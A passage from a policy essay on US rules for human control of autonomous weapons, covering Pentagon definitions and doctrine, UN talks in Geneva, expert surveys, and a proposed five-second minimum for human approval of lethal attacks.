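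The content of the update is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. A small change in the definitions could matter more than a new principle. For instance, if the Pentagon widened "specific target group" to include every tank of one model in an area, many autonomous weapons would be reclassified as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even with the words "human judgment" left in place.

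International rules are further away. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

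This decision bears on one of the few real forecasts about regulation, Miller's expectation in the 2024 War College report that the great powers would reject a binding treaty. Their positions in Geneva fit his forecast, but the result won't be known before late 2028. Of the US practitioners, 61% wanted their government to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Anyone who used their answers to predict how hard Washington would push for such an agreement would have been misled.

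### Do red lines predict policy only for nuclear weapons?

The simplest interpretation of this record is that experts' red lines predict policy on nuclear weapons but not on conventional ones. Nearly all practitioners wanted humans to decide on nuclear use, the Biden administration had put that in writing, and a Republican-led Senate committee voted to make a version of it law. A much smaller majority would propose a red line against lethal autonomy without human authorisation. The Pentagon had punished a supplier for insisting on a similar limit before the survey began, and US doctrine describes a future in which machines initiate actions.

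The nuclear half of this interpretation is weak because the survey did not predict the rule; it found 96% support two years after the government had adopted it. The survey might have predicted that the rule would last, but the June memorandum apparently removed it. The Senate draft counts in the survey's favour only if Congress passes it.

For conventional weapons, the red line is hard to assess because "human authorisation" is ambiguous. Current US policy already satisfies it if respondents meant approval of the mission, but US policy has never satisfied it if they meant approval at the point of weapon release. Either way, the government did not abandon a rule that the experts had expected it to keep.

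The difference may also simply reflect how much each rule would hinder the armed forces. Forbidding a machine to launch nuclear weapons hinders them very little, because hardly any officer wants one to, but they could lose battles in which the enemy jams the radio if their drones can't attack without approval. How much a rule hinders the armed forces also affects how experts answer, and two kinds of weapon are too few to tell whether experts' opinions help predict policy beyond that.

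### Has written policy changed at all?

Another interpretation is that the rules on human approval have barely changed and only the language about the future has. A lot of evidence supports this. The Directive's 2023 text is still the latest public version, and the April doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop. The Senate draft would turn the Directive's existing standard and reviews into law. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to finish reviewing weapons once they receive the necessary information, but it doesn't change the rules for using them in operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

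Officials used this language before it entered doctrine. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a "human on the loop". DiNapoli also quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every decision a machine makes. By 2026 the Pentagon had formally approved doctrine that took this view.

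That move is a change in written policy, since officers plan and train with doctrine in mind. The policy that suppliers must accept any lawful use is also new and has already had large consequences. It removed a restriction some companies had placed on their products, but it did not change which approvals the military requires of its own officers.

On balance, the evidence fits this second interpretation better for conventional weapons. The main test will be the replacement for Directive 3000.09. If it keeps the senior reviews and the wording on human judgment, the main rule will have changed very little despite three years of talk about autonomy. Dropping either would be a substantial change, and none of the surveys or games produced a probability for it.

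### Could the law set a minimum time for a decision?

Some proposals try to turn research on human judgment directly into a rule. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defences against fast threats would be exempt.

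The group bases the figure on studies of how quickly people understand a new situation. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The proposal cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and research on how soldiers tell friend from foe. Five seconds may be too short for many targets, because an officer deciding whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor has a harder task than a driver looking up at a road.

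Other evidence in the proposal supports the same conclusion. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado by accident in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds. The group argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless in so short a time. By that reasoning, a five-second minimum would allow many approvals that are no better than automatic fire. The West Point cadets had at least seven seconds to identify each aircraft and still followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. At five seconds per target, one officer could approve 720 targets an hour, and nobody could exercise much judgment at that rate.

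The group acknowledges that time alone is not enough and calls five seconds a minimum. It also wants training, screens that show the basis for a recommendation, and certification of AI systems before the military signs a contract. Extra seconds would not have helped in another Patriot accident from the same war. The crew had put its launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. The officer in charge then ordered them back to ready, apparently not realising that this would make them fire automatically.

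The main objection to any minimum review time is that some threats arrive too fast. Suppose a ship's gun can hit missiles within 1.5 kilometres, and a missile approaches at 300 metres a second. If a five-second wait starts when the missile comes into range, the missile hits the ship just as the gun becomes free to fire. If the wait starts when radar detects the missile, say 15 kilometres away, the officer has 50 seconds before impact. That is enough time to review one missile, but reviewing twenty for five seconds each would take 100 seconds.

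The exemption for time-critical defence deals with this case, and it resembles the Directive's existing exemption of many defensive weapons from senior review. Its boundary would be hard to draw. For example, a munition that destroys a missile launcher about to fire is defending someone, but it may be searching for targets deep in enemy territory, where a mistake could kill civilians.

Jamming is harder to deal with, because a person who has lost contact with a weapon can't approve an attack, whether they have five seconds or five minutes. The proposal lets commanders waive the approval requirement in such cases. In a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is constant, commanders might need the waiver every day, and the law would then mainly give Congress a record of how often they had gone without human approval.
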